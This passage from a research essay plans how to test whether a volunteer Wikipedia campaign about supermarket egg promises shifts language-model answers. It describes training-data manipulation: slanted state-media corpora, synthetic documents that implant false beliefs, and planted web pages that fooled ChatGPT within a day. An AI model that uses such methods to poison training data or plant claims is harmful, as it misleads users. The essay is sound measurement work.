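With ten answers per company, the factor is 3.7, so each group needs about 1,310 answers, or about 130 companies.

| Answers per company | Factor | Companies per group | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 355 | 355 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 156 | 780 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 131 | 1,310 |
| 50 | 15.7 | 111 | 5,570 |

Collecting ten answers per company instead of one cuts the number of companies needed by more than half. Collecting fifty instead of ten reduces it by only about 20 more, and no number of answers can bring it below about 107. This limits what can be tested with PAW's campaign, which covers 115 pages, some of them about politicians and public bodies rather than companies.

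A researcher who collected ten answers per company and ignored the correlation between them would get a standard error about half its true size. This mistake seems common. Kaplan cites a 2026 finding that the standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

Asking about the same companies before and after the edits can reduce the number needed. Some chains have had so much press coverage that a model mentions their hens in most answers, and others almost never come up. Subtracting each company's earlier rate from its later one removes these lasting differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same approach for comparing two models, using the difference on each question. If r is the correlation between companies' rates before and after:

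companies needed ≈ 131 × (1 − r)

With r = 0.6, about 53 companies are enough, each with ten answers before and ten after. In this example r can't exceed about 0.81, because ten answers give only a rough estimate of each company's rate, so the test needs at least about 25 companies.

That calculation assumes that only the edits changed between the two sets of answers. If the later model was also trained on newer text, researchers have to subtract the average change for unedited companies, which adds noise. With r = 0.6, they would then need about 105 edited and 105 unedited companies, compared with 131 in each group for a single comparison after the edits. At r = 0.5 both methods need the same number of companies, and below that the before-and-after comparison needs more.

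## Experiments that change the training text

Comparing edited companies with unedited ones works only if the two groups are otherwise alike, and volunteers don't choose articles at random. PAW's editors may have picked chains that were already in the news for their eggs. A newer model's output would then include more about those chains' eggs even if nobody had edited their Wikipedia articles.

Researchers can avoid this problem by training two models that differ only in the volunteer's paragraph, as Speck and Shepard did on a small scale with their short passages. Both models train on the same newspaper reports and get the same post-training, so only the paragraph or chance can explain a difference in their answers.

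A model's answers can change between training runs even when the text stays the same. Nadkarni and colleagues selected science and general knowledge questions that a model with 7 billion parameters had answered correctly at a certain point in pretraining. When they repeated the last part of that training with the same text, the model got 78 to 85 per cent of the questions right. They attribute the lost answers to small random differences that arise when many processors share the work. A researcher who had changed the text and trained only once might have attributed all the lost answers to the change, so each version of the text needs several runs.

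To keep costs down, researchers train a finished model a little further, repeat a short part of pretraining, or combine many experiments in one training run.

### Chinese state media

The strongest evidence that slanted text can change a model's answers comes from research on Chinese state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies of how government control of the press affects models through their training text.

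They first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl, for passages shared with government-scripted newspaper articles or with articles from an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword. In the second study, commercial models completed 3 to 10 per cent of distinctive phrases from these articles, so the models had probably trained on the articles.

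Three other studies compared answers in different languages. When GPT-3.5 was asked about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English, human raters judged its answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75 per cent of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was close to half. Commercial models' answers to questions from real users showed the same pattern for China. Across 37 countries, models tended to describe a government more favourably in the country's own language where the press was less free. These comparisons can't separate the effect of state media from other differences between languages, such as what ordinary people write about their governments.

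For the remaining study, Waight and colleagues changed the training text. They used Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, and gave separate copies further pretraining on one of three corpora:

- newspaper articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, which the government had not scripted
- Chinese web pages from CulturaX, excluding any that resembled the state material

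For each scripted article, they found an unscripted one on the same broad topic, from the same year and of similar length. This gave them 41,517 articles of each kind, which they put in the same order by topic, year and length. They matched the web pages to the scripted articles only by length.

The researchers trained each copy of the model on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens and saved its parameters after every 6,400 examples. They then gave each saved version, and the original model, the same post-training on about 6,700 mostly English instructions with answers, and asked them all 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. For each question, GPT-4o compared the saved version's answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to China.

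After 6,400 scripted examples, the new answer won almost 80 per cent of the time on questions in Chinese, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if further training had made no difference. The other two corpora also made answers more favourable, but by less. After all 64,000 examples, the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The model trained on web pages answered yes, as the original had. Both models trained on news answered no, but the one trained on unscripted news described a mixed system, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

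The same pattern appeared when Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. The effect was smaller when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese. Post-training in the language of the questions may therefore partly reverse the effect of slanted text.

### What the matched articles add

All three corpora made answers about China more favourable, so some of the 80 per cent must come from training on Chinese text of any kind. The unscripted articles, like the scripted ones, came from controlled newspapers and covered similar topics, so the gap between their results is much better evidence of the scripts' effect than a comparison with the original model alone. The match is still rough, because a topic could be as broad as local politics and the scripted articles may have mentioned national leaders more often.

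The study of PAW's edits lacked a control of this kind.

The 80 per cent figure shows how often an answer became more favourable, but not by how much. It is also less precise than a figure based on 144 independent answers would be, because many of the questions repeat one template with a different leader or institution. The confidence intervals account for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs.

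Waight and colleagues also asked about five other countries, and those answers changed much less. This is limited evidence that the effects of slanted text stay close to its subject, because they ran no equivalence test and news about Chinese politics has little bearing on questions about Germany.

### The difference in scale

The 3.1 million matching documents outnumber PAW's 125 edits by about 25,000 to one, though most of them share only some passages with state articles. Waight and colleagues also point out that the documents outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by 41 to one. That ratio understates Wikipedia's share of training data, because developers often add a Wikipedia dump separately. When the researchers searched CulturaX for Wikipedia's text instead of its web address, the ratio fell to 12 to one.

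The training experiment used less text, but still far more than PAW wrote. The first 6,400 examples held up to 3.3 million tokens, which is up to about 140 times as much text as PAW's 118 welfare passages if those have 200 tokens each. The state articles were also the only text in that stage of training, and they came just before post-training. The researchers warn that text a model has seen recently influences it more, and that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

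They expect an institution to have the most influence if it produces a lot of text, repeats its key phrases, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country. PAW has written little, its edits state many different facts, and English dominates most training data. The experiment suggests that slanted text can change a model's answers and that the change can survive post-training, but it doesn't show that a campaign of PAW's size can do this.

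### Repeating part of pretraining

Further pretraining adds text to a finished model. Nadkarni and colleagues instead changed text that a model had trained on early in pretraining. They used two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, because the developers had published the training text in order, along with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Their method has three stages:

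1. Select test questions that the model first answered correctly at a certain checkpoint and kept answering correctly afterwards.
2. Search the text it had trained on just before that checkpoint for relevant documents. For a question about the capital of France, these are documents that contain both "France" and "Paris".
3. Replace these documents with unrelated ones of the same length, return to the previous checkpoint, and repeat the training.

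Everything else stays the same, including the order of the remaining text. The researchers ran each version of this experiment five times.

The researchers replaced between 0.5 and 4.7 per cent of documents, depending on the model and the stage of training. Accuracy on the selected questions fell, while accuracy on other questions barely changed. The models still scored 31 to 67 percentage points higher than they would have by always giving the most common answer to that type of question. Documents that named both parts of a fact, such as France and Paris, had helped, but the models learned many of the facts without them.

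Learning stopped completely only when the researchers replaced every document that named either the subject or the answer, which was 17 to 44 per cent of all documents. They suggest that the smaller change may have failed to stop all learning because the models learned some facts from earlier text, or by connecting several documents that each held part of the answer.

For harder questions, the researchers used keyword search to find relevant documents and replaced up to 1,000 per question. This table shows the percentage of selected questions that each model answered correctly.

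| Test | Model | Original text | Relevant documents replaced | Always choosing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | 1B | 89.8 | 48.3 | 25.0 |
| SciQ | 7B | 80.6 | 50.6 | 25.0 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 1B | 88.7 | 70.2 | 27.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 7B | 78.0 | 65.3 | 27.6 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 1B | 89.8 | 76.0 | 26.9 |
| MMLU | 7B | 84.8 | 46.8 | 26.9 |

Adding relevant documents had the opposite effect. The researchers chose SciQ questions that the larger model would normally learn only later, and moved the relevant documents earlier in training. Accuracy rose from 12 to 59 per cent.

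In an extra test that helps with a question left open by the study of PAW's edits, they put in documents about the same kind of fact, such as the capitals of other countries, instead of unrelated documents. Learning suffered about as much as before, so text on the general subject didn't replace text about the particular fact. If this also holds for companies, a model won't learn what one supermarket has promised from reports about other supermarkets' eggs. PAW's edits could then add something that general writing about animal welfare doesn't, at least for facts that few other texts state.

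### Changing an association

Nadkarni and colleagues used the same method to study gender bias, which resembles a brand's association with caged hens more than knowledge of a capital city does. In their test, the model reads a sentence with two professions and a pronoun, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and chooses which person the pronoun refers to. They measured bias as the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that go against it.

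The researchers changed "he" to "she", or the reverse, in documents that mention a stereotyped profession. The edits affected 4 to 12 per cent of documents but only 0.4 to 0.7 per cent of tokens. After the researchers repeated that part of training with the edited text, the difference in accuracy shrank for both model sizes and for both male and female stereotypes. It shrank more in the smaller model, which had been more biased before the change. The pronouns didn't account for all of the bias. Each test used only 18 to 91 pairs of sentences, so the size of the change is uncertain.

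A small change in wording can therefore weaken an association if it affects enough documents. To do the same for a supermarket, someone would have to change a large share of the documents that mention it, including news stories and reviews, but PAW can edit only the Wikipedia article.

All of these experiments took place early in pretraining, when the models were learning quickly. The 7-billion-parameter model had gone through only about 3,000 training steps. The researchers didn't train the altered models to the end, so they can't tell how much of the difference would have lasted.

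### Many experiments in one run

If each experiment affects only a small part of the training text, researchers can run several at once. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 210 billion tokens. The run included ten experiments, which together changed 1.8 per cent of the text. The researchers compared this model with the original OLMo 2 model of the same size. They also trained models of three other sizes, up to 2.7 billion parameters.

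In one experiment, researchers placed test questions with their correct answers in the training text. Including the questions four times raised the test score by about one percentage point, and including them 144 times raised it by 19. By comparison, even on generous assumptions, a model would train on the passages from PAW's Wikipedia campaign only nine times, among about 70 times as much text as in the experiment, and those passages aren't written as answers to questions.

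Another experiment tested how often a fact must appear in the training text before a model learns it. The researchers wrote texts about invented people and things. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the facts and adjusted how often the texts appeared. By the end, the model had trained on 26 million tokens of this material and answered 25 per cent of questions about it correctly.

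When experiments are combined in one training run, one can affect the results of another. Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore developed a check to run before the main training. It continues pretraining from an existing checkpoint for short periods to test whether the text for one experiment changes the outcome of another. They found only negligible effects among their ten experiments. The check did detect links they expected from earlier work between some standard tests for language models, so it can find interference. They also repeated five earlier studies within the same run and got similar results, which is further evidence that the experiments had little effect on each other.

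Each of PAW's 115 pages could serve as a small experiment in the same way. But unlike the ten experiments, which had little in common, PAW's pages all concern animals, so one page could affect the results for another. For example, a model that learns in training that ten supermarkets have made a promise may guess that an eleventh has made one too. Researchers would need to run the interference check on PAW's own pages.

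### Implanting a belief

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model believe a particular false claim through synthetic document finetuning. They described an imaginary world in which the claim was true, and had a language model write 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them. They did this separately for each of 24 claims.

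One claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To find out how deeply the model had absorbed a claim, the researchers used other tests as well as direct questions. The last column of this table lists similar tests that could be used for the egg promise.

| Test | Example for the cake claim | Possible version for the egg promise |
|---|---|---|
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven | Draft the chain's egg-buying plan for 2028 |
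| Indirect consequence | Describe heat-related safety rules in commercial bakeries | Explain what the chain's egg suppliers have to change |
| Rough estimate | Estimate a bakery's maintenance budget | Estimate how many caged hens the chain's suppliers will need in 2028 |
| Challenge | Defend the claim against another model over four turns | Respond to someone who insists that the chain promised nothing |

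The experiments also used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to separate true statements from false ones based on a model's internal activity. If a probe classifies an implanted claim as true, the model probably represents that claim in a similar way to what it learned in pretraining.

Plausible claims usually passed all these tests, but claims that contradicted basic knowledge did worse. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified the error when the researchers asked it to find mistakes in a text. The egg promise is an ordinary event that the training text is unlikely to contradict, so it should be among the easier claims to implant.

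When the researchers instead stated the claim in the prompt, the model used it in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Live search also puts text in the prompt, so a chatbot that finds the egg promise online may abandon it more easily than one that learned it in training. But the researchers tested false claims, and a chatbot might be less likely to abandon a true statement with a link to a newspaper.

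Training can also make a model bring up the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions, as happened in early versions of the method. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by adding the web pages and putting a special tag at the start of each synthetic document. The problem seems to come partly from training on so much text about one thing. If so, experiments that fine-tune a model on a campaign's edits may exaggerate spillover as well as the intended effect.

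The method succeeds using far more text than a volunteer could write. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained its comparison models on 10,000 documents per fact, fewer than 40,000 but still thousands of times more than one paragraph. Slocum and colleagues also started with a model that had already gone through post-training, so their results don't show whether an implanted belief would survive post-training.

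### How far these experiments are from a real campaign

The experiments differ from a Wikipedia campaign most clearly in how much of the training text they changed.

| Experiment | Text added or changed | Share of the text in that part of training |
|---|---|---|
| Waight and colleagues, first saved version | Up to 3.3 million tokens | 100% |
| Slocum and colleagues, one claim | 40,000 documents | 50% of documents |
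| Nadkarni and colleagues, facts such as capitals | Documents naming subject and answer | 0.5 to 4.7% of documents |
| Nadkarni and colleagues, gender bias | Pronouns | 0.4 to 0.7% of tokens |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk, invented facts | 26 million tokens | 0.012% of tokens |
| PAW's edits, nine exposures in 15 trillion tokens | About 212,000 tokens | 0.0000014% of tokens |

Even the invented facts made up a share of the training text almost 9,000 times as large as PAW's edits would. None of these experiments used real Wikipedia edits either, so nobody can infer the effect of PAW's campaign from their results, but their methods can be used to measure it.

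### A test that could settle the question

A decisive experiment needs a model with public training text and checkpoints, such as Olmo 3. Bordt and Pawelczyk have published software for running this kind of experiment on it. Wikipedia's revision history supplies the real articles before and after each edit. Researchers would use only edits whose wording doesn't appear in the text the checkpoint was trained on, and would remove any copies from the remaining training text. They would keep independent news reports of the same facts, because a commercial model would be trained on those too.

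Each article would then appear in one of four versions:

| Version | What the model trains on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Old | The article before the edit | Nothing about eggs |
| Edited | The article after the edit | The chain promised to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027, and an animal welfare organisation has criticised it for slow progress |
| Neutral | The edited article, with text of equal length on another subject in place of the edit | A paragraph about how the chain expanded in the 1990s |
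| Reframed | The edited article, with the same facts as told by someone outside the campaign | The chain is moving to cage-free eggs and aims to finish by 2027, though one organisation considers this too slow |

The difference between the edited and old versions is the full effect of the volunteer's work. Comparing the edited and neutral versions shows whether that effect comes from the content of the paragraph or from having more text about the company. Comparing the edited and reframed versions tests the effect of the campaign's wording, but not the effect of choosing to write about eggs, because both versions mention them. The neutral version is the right comparison for that.

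The old article is shorter, so the researchers would fill the gap with unrelated web text to keep the rest of the training the same. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the study should write the reframed version from a list of facts, and another person should check that it includes every fact on the list and no others.

### Exposures and repeated runs

The number of exposures should start at a realistic level and rise well beyond it, for example 1, 3, 9, 30, 100 and 300. If nine exposures change nothing and 100 do, the experiment shows roughly how much larger a campaign would have to be. Without the higher numbers, a result of no change could mean that the test was too weak.

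A short run can't space exposures as far apart as a full one. If the researchers continue pretraining for 50 billion tokens, nine exposures come about 5.6 billion tokens apart, compared with about 660 billion over Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens of main pretraining. The model would have much less time to forget between exposures, so the short run would probably exaggerate the effect. To correct for this, the researchers could continue training some models on ordinary text after the last exposure and test them at intervals to see how fast the effect fades.

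Testing four versions at six exposure counts with five random seeds would take 120 runs. Giving different pages different exposure counts within the same run would reduce this to 20. Each count would then apply to about 19 of PAW's 115 pages in a run, and to about 96 different pages over the five seeds if the researchers gave each page a different count for each seed. For each seed, the runs for all four versions should start from the same checkpoint and keep the same text order. Repeating a few runs with nothing changed would show how much variation comes from the hardware.

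Mixing pages in this way works for facts about particular companies, but not for a model's general attitude to animals, because every page in a run could contribute to that attitude. For general questions, the researchers would need extra runs in which all pages have the same number of exposures.

Every model should then get the same post-training, and the researchers should ask it target and off-target queries both before and after.

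### Which result would support which claim

| Claim | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The campaign changes answers on its subject | With nine exposures or fewer, and after post-training, models trained on the edited articles state the added facts more often than models trained on the old ones |
| The content of the edits causes the change | The edited version also has a larger effect than the neutral one |
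| Models learn facts and not just vocabulary | The edited version makes "2027" more likely as the deadline, but not other years |
| The campaign's wording matters | Answers differ in stance between the edited and reframed versions, though they state the same facts |
| Other answers stay the same | Target answers change, and every group of off-target queries passes an equivalence test at the same number of exposures |
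| The campaign changes a model's values | Compared with the neutral version, the edited one changes answers about the treatment of animals in general, with no edited company in the question |

If nine exposures don't change the model's answers about eggs, we would expect its answers about store counts to stay the same too. Stronger evidence that the training text doesn't affect other answers would come from a number of exposures at which the model has clearly learned the egg promise but its answers on other matters still haven't changed.

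If the edited and reframed versions have the same effect, PAW's influence comes from the facts it added, and any careful editor could have had the same effect by adding them. If the edited version makes a model more critical of the supermarket than the reframed one does, the wording has its own effect. That would be more worrying for developers and Wikipedia's editors, because the wording could slant a model's answers even when every fact in the article is correct.

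## Testing released models

Shoppers use released products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, whose training text outsiders cannot inspect or change. Researchers can still track Wikipedia edits and compare answers from models released before and after each edit. But most of these products also search the web, so a changed answer may come from a search rather than from training.

### A web page that changed answers in a day

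In February 2026 the BBC published a test by its technology reporter Thomas Germain. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he ranked the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists in an article on his own little-visited website. He invented a contest in South Dakota and put himself first. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating his ranking as fact. He also made up traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI summary named two.

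No developer trains and releases a model in a day, so the claims must have reached the answers through search. The contest never took place, so at first Germain's page was the only possible source, which makes the test convincing without a control group. But it was an easy case because, as Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out, hardly anyone had ever searched for the topic, so his page had no competition. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take his title with an article of her own, the chatbot still named Germain. He thinks this happened because his BBC story and several blogs had by then repeated the claim, even though the BBC story said it was false.

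Chatbots seem harder to mislead when many other pages cover a subject. Michigan Public's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test in which chatbots debunked false narratives roughly three quarters of the time.

The New York Times reported in July 2026 that politicians were learning to change what chatbots tell voters about them. According to Point.md's *Политики в США научились менять информацию о себе у чат-ботов*, a Russian-language summary of the report, chatbots used to give only basic facts about Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running in a primary for the Missouri legislature. After Lloyd added questions and answers about himself to his website, the chatbots passed this information on. The report also describes changes to Wikipedia as a common tactic, but Lloyd's case concerns his own website, so it isn't evidence about Wikipedia edits. Even without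 his additions, the chatbots might have found more about him as the primary approached.

Less than two weeks before the 2026 midterm elections, ChatGPT was asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. It put the Democrat Sean McCann at the top of its answer and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, which looks like a local newspaper. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) found that the site had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. A security firm connected it to 36 similar sites, and NPR couldn't find out who runs them. If answers about McCann changed after a Wikipedia edit, a researcher could easily credit the edit with an effect that came from the Beacon.

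### How often assistants cite Wikipedia

An edit can reach an answer through live search only if the assistant reads the Wikipedia article. Published counts of how often assistants do so range from under 1 per cent to 80 per cent, so the frequency is hard to determine.

*Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared the sources that ChatGPT's search feature and Google use. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think-tank, put about 180 questions on three international conflicts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and told them each time to cite their sources. The other counts come from companies that sell marketing tools. Southern's *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (2026) reports data from one of them, Ahrefs. Ong's *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (2025) gives Ahrefs's monthly ranking.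 Meltwater's *AI search visibility report September 2026* (2026) covers eight assistants and consumer topics such as fast food and banking.

| Source | What it measures | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| FDD | Share of questions that drew a Wikipedia citation, late 2025 | 80% |
| *Answer Bubbles* | Share of queries, ChatGPT's search feature | 49% |
| *Answer Bubbles* | Share of queries, Google's AI summaries | 28% |
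| Southern | Share of tracked US ChatGPT answers, March 2026 | 14.1% |
| Southern | The same, September 2026 | 2.9% |
| Ong | Share of US ChatGPT citations to its 50 most-cited sites, November 2026 | 10.1% |
| Meltwater | Share of all citations, eight assistants, September 2026 | 0.6% |

The highest figures come from tests that made the assistant search or cite. In ordinary use it often does neither. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Links Out Most On Travel Questions* reports an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that only 6.8 per cent of ChatGPT answers on US desktop computers contained any citation in May 2026. If that is right, Ahrefs' figure for March can't describe ordinary use, because it would mean that Wikipedia alone appeared in twice as many answers as all websites together did two months later. Ahrefs' prompts presumably call for a search more often than everyday questions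 do.

How often ChatGPT cites Wikipedia also depends on the topic. In *Answer Bubbles*, its search feature cited Wikipedia for 74 per cent of queries about music but 35 per cent of those about business, the lowest share of any topic. In the answers collected for *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), 64 per cent of ChatGPT's citations went to brands' own websites. A shopper who asks about a supermarket's eggs may therefore get the chain's own account of its promise, without the criticism that the volunteer added.

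Changes in the sources ChatGPT uses, such as the fall between March and September, could distort a test of Wikipedia edits. Infobae's *Un análisis revela que ChatGPT cita cada vez menos a Reddit* (2026), which describes the same Ahrefs data, reports that ChatGPT moved towards original sources such as regulators, scientific databases and official brand sites. If a researcher had tested PAW's edits with search switched on in March and again in September, facts from Wikipedia might have become rarer in the answers even if every edit had stayed in place.

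### Telling search and training apart

Researchers can usually avoid search by using an API, the connection through which a program sends questions to a model, because search normally runs there only if the program requests it. A chat app may search without the user asking it to. Southern reports that 14.4 per cent of free ChatGPT answers to people who hadn't logged in involved a search. Researchers can check whether search is still on by asking about events after the model's release, such as last night's football scores, which a model can't keep getting right without searching.

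Results from an API don't always match the app. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, reports that the API cited the same websites as ChatGPT more often than it cited the same pages. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) used the public web pages of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Qwen Chat because they may have filters that the APIs lack. A researcher can use the API to find out what a model has learned, but should repeat some questions in the app before claiming anything about what shoppers read.

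An answer without a citation may still come from a search. Ahrefs (2026) analysed 1.4 million prompts and found that ChatGPT cited only about half of the pages it retrieved. *What Drives AI Citations?* found that 95.8 per cent of answers from Perplexity, which is known for its search service, had no citation, compared with 30.8 per cent for ChatGPT and 15.6 per cent for Gemini.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, remove this doubt. Researchers can run one on a computer with no internet connection, so anything it states about the egg promise must come from its training or the question. The file never changes, so another team can repeat the test years later. Researchers can also directly measure the probability the model assigns to the right answer. However, most shoppers use closed products, which may have learned from different text.

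When testing search itself, researchers should save every answer with its citations, the time, and the version of the Wikipedia article then live. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) notes that Perplexity and OpenAI's SearchGPT return citations as separate fields, while Gemini's have to be extracted from its response text. Reverted edits are especially useful because, after a revert, the promise should soon disappear only from answers that relied on the live article.

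| What the researcher sees | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The chatbot states the promise only with search on, and cites the article | Live search |
| It states the promise with search on, but cites nothing | Either route |
| An offline model states the promise | Training, on Wikipedia or on another text |
| Newer offline models state it and older ones don't | Training on newer text, which may include the edit |

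Even the last pattern could come from newer news reports, which the newer models also trained on. Researchers need a comparison group to show that Wikipedia was the source.

### Comparing models from before and after an edit

Wikipedia's revision history gives the date of every edit, and many developers publish a training cutoff for each model. Researchers can therefore look for an older model whose cutoff comes before a set of edits and a newer one whose cutoff comes after them. They ask both about the edited companies and about similar companies whose articles nobody edited in this way. The method is called difference-in-differences:

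effect = (edited, newer model − edited, older model) − (unedited, newer model − unedited, older model)

Each term is the share of answers that state the fact in question. The second bracket estimates how much that share would have changed without the edits. It is needed because the newer model may give more accurate answers about every supermarket.

Suppose that volunteers added egg promises to the articles on 40 supermarkets during 2024, and that another 40 chains had made similar promises which their articles don't mention. Researchers question three models from one developer, with search off, and get these invented results:

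| Share of answers stating the chain's promise | Cutoff end of 2022 | Cutoff end of 2023 | Cutoff end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 edited chains | 14% | 20% | 34% |
| 40 unedited chains | 13% | 18% | 26% |

From the second model to the third, the share rises by 14 points for the edited chains and 8 points for the unedited ones:

(34 − 20) − (26 − 18) = 6 percentage points

Comparing only the newer model with the older one would have made the edits appear responsible for all 14 points. The same calculation for the first two models serves as a check. The edits came after the second model's cutoff, so the result should be near zero, and it is: (20 − 14) − (18 − 13) = 1 point. A result of 5 or 6 points would have meant that models were already learning about these chains faster than about the others, even without the edits.

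With only 40 chains per group, a 6-point result is weak evidence. By the earlier calculation, researchers would need about 105 in each group to detect even a 10-point effect reliably, and PAW's 115 pages don't include enough companies for that. But Wikipedia's history contains a vast number of sourced additions by people who aren't part of any campaign, and a study that used thousands of them could detect much smaller effects. It would measure the effect of Wikipedia edits in general, which may be more useful.

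The choice of unedited chains to compare against matters most in this method. PAW's volunteers didn't pick chains at random, so a random sample of other chains would be a poor match. A better comparison group is the chains that the same volunteers edited after the newer model's cutoff, because they considered those worth editing too. Their reasons for editing some pages first could still skew the comparison.

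Researchers would test for spillover by running the same calculation on off-target questions, such as store counts, and applying an equivalence test to the result.

### Why the comparison can mislead

News coverage is the biggest threat to this comparison. A chain that has just made a promise gets press reports that an unedited chain with no new promise doesn't, so subtracting the change in models' answers about unedited chains doesn't remove the effect of the news.

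Researchers should therefore choose edits made long after the event. If a chain made its promise in 2016 and a volunteer added it to Wikipedia only in 2024, both models could have trained on the original reports. The promise itself would then be less likely to explain a jump between the models, unless the story returned to the news in 2024. An anniversary or a new complaint could bring it back, so researchers should count the news articles about each promise each year and compare chains with similar counts.

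Besides having different training text, a newer model may be larger, give longer answers, or follow instructions better. Subtracting the change for unedited chains removes the effect of these differences only if they raise the rates in both groups by the same number of points. For example, a new model might state every promise one and a half times as often as the old one. If edited chains start at 20 per cent and unedited chains at 10 per cent, their rates rise to 30 and 15 per cent. The formula then gives an effect of 5 points, even though the edits had no influence. Matching the groups on their starting rates avoids most of this problem.

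Off-target questions can help here too. If answers about the edited chains improve by 6 points more than answers about other chains on egg questions, but also by 4 points more on store counts, the newer model is probably more accurate about the edited chains in general. Subtracting those 4 points leaves only 2 to attribute to the edits. This correction assumes that the edits don't affect answers about store counts, so researchers can't use the same questions to test for spillover.

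A result from one pair of models could also be a coincidence. For example, the developer might have licensed a trade magazine that happens to write mostly about the edited chains. Comparing models from several developers makes such a coincidence less likely to decide the result, but these models are not fully independent because many developers use the same Wikipedia dumps and web crawls.

A model can also change while keeping the same name. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, describes a team that put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day in 2024 and found that the models' associations between candidates and certain traits shifted over time. Anyone who records an old model's answers this year and a new model's answers next year should therefore retest the old model alongside the new one.

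The third weakness is that a model's cutoff date can be misleading. Cheng and colleagues found that a model's knowledge of Wikipedia can lag years behind the newest dump in its training data, so a "newer" model may have learned mostly from articles without the edit. This makes a real effect look smaller. If the newer model had effectively learned from only 60 per cent of the edited versions, a true effect of 10 points would appear as 6. Researchers can leave out edits made within about a year of either cutoff and test each model on events with known dates. For open-weight models, they can also check which version of the edited section the model predicts best.

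This design is cheap, and researchers could use it now on existing models. But they can't be sure that the edited and unedited chains would have changed equally without the edits, a problem that randomly choosing which chains to edit solves.

### Drawing lots for real edits

Volunteers always have more articles to improve than time to improve them. Instead of choosing the order themselves, they could let chance decide it. A test might work like this:

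1. Volunteers draft additions to about 210 companies' articles. Each one has to be accurate, well sourced and useful to readers, so that they would be glad to make it without any experiment.
2. Researchers pair companies of similar size, country and article length, and toss a coin for each pair. One company gets its addition now and the other goes on a waiting list.
3. They publish the questions, the scoring rules and the planned analysis in advance, and a checksum of the list of pages. The checksum lets them prove later that they didn't alter the list, without revealing it to other editors now.
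4. They question each new model about all the companies, with search off.
5. After about a year, volunteers update the waiting additions and make those too.

Because a coin flip assigns the groups, they differ only by chance in news coverage, fame and the volunteers' preferences. The researchers can compare the two groups within a single model, so differences between models in size or post-training don't matter. They don't need an older model, although asking one the same questions improves precision. Once the waiting additions are on Wikipedia and newer models have trained on them, the gap between the groups should shrink, which provides a second check.

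Three teams have already randomised useful additions to Wikipedia, though to study people, not AI. In *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017), Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley had graduate students write 43 articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked, then published a random half. They compared the wording of later scientific papers with both the published and unpublished articles, and estimated that the published ones influenced about one word in 300 in related papers.

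In *Wikipedia Matters* (2023), Marit Hinnosaar, Toomas Hinnosaar, Michael Kummer and Olga Slivko added text and photographs to randomly chosen articles on Spanish cities in several foreign-language editions. Because Spanish hotel statistics record where guests come from, the team could check whether a city attracted more visitors from the countries whose edition had the expanded article. Overnight stays rose by about 9 per cent, mostly because of additions to short, incomplete pages.

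The experiment with judges most resembled a campaign that writes about a single field. For *Trial by Internet* (2022), Thompson, Brian Flanagan and colleagues had law students write more than 150 articles on Irish Supreme Court decisions, and published a random half. Judges cited the decisions with a published article over 20 per cent more often than those without one. The increase came mainly from the High Court, a lower court. The wording of judgments suggested that judges had also drawn on the articles' text.

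These results show that treating a random half of a few dozen or a few hundred pages can be enough to detect an effect, and that volunteers and students can write useful articles for such a test. They don't show how large the effect on a language model would be. A tourist can book a hotel after reading a page once, but a model may forget what it learned from a single exposure.

But readers can add to an edit's effect on a model. If scientists, judges and reporters repeat what they read on Wikipedia, their texts also enter training corpora and may outlast the edit. A lottery measures the combined effect of the page and these later copies, which is what a campaign would want to know, but it can't show how much came from the Wikipedia text alone.

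### When additions spread, disappear or take effect late

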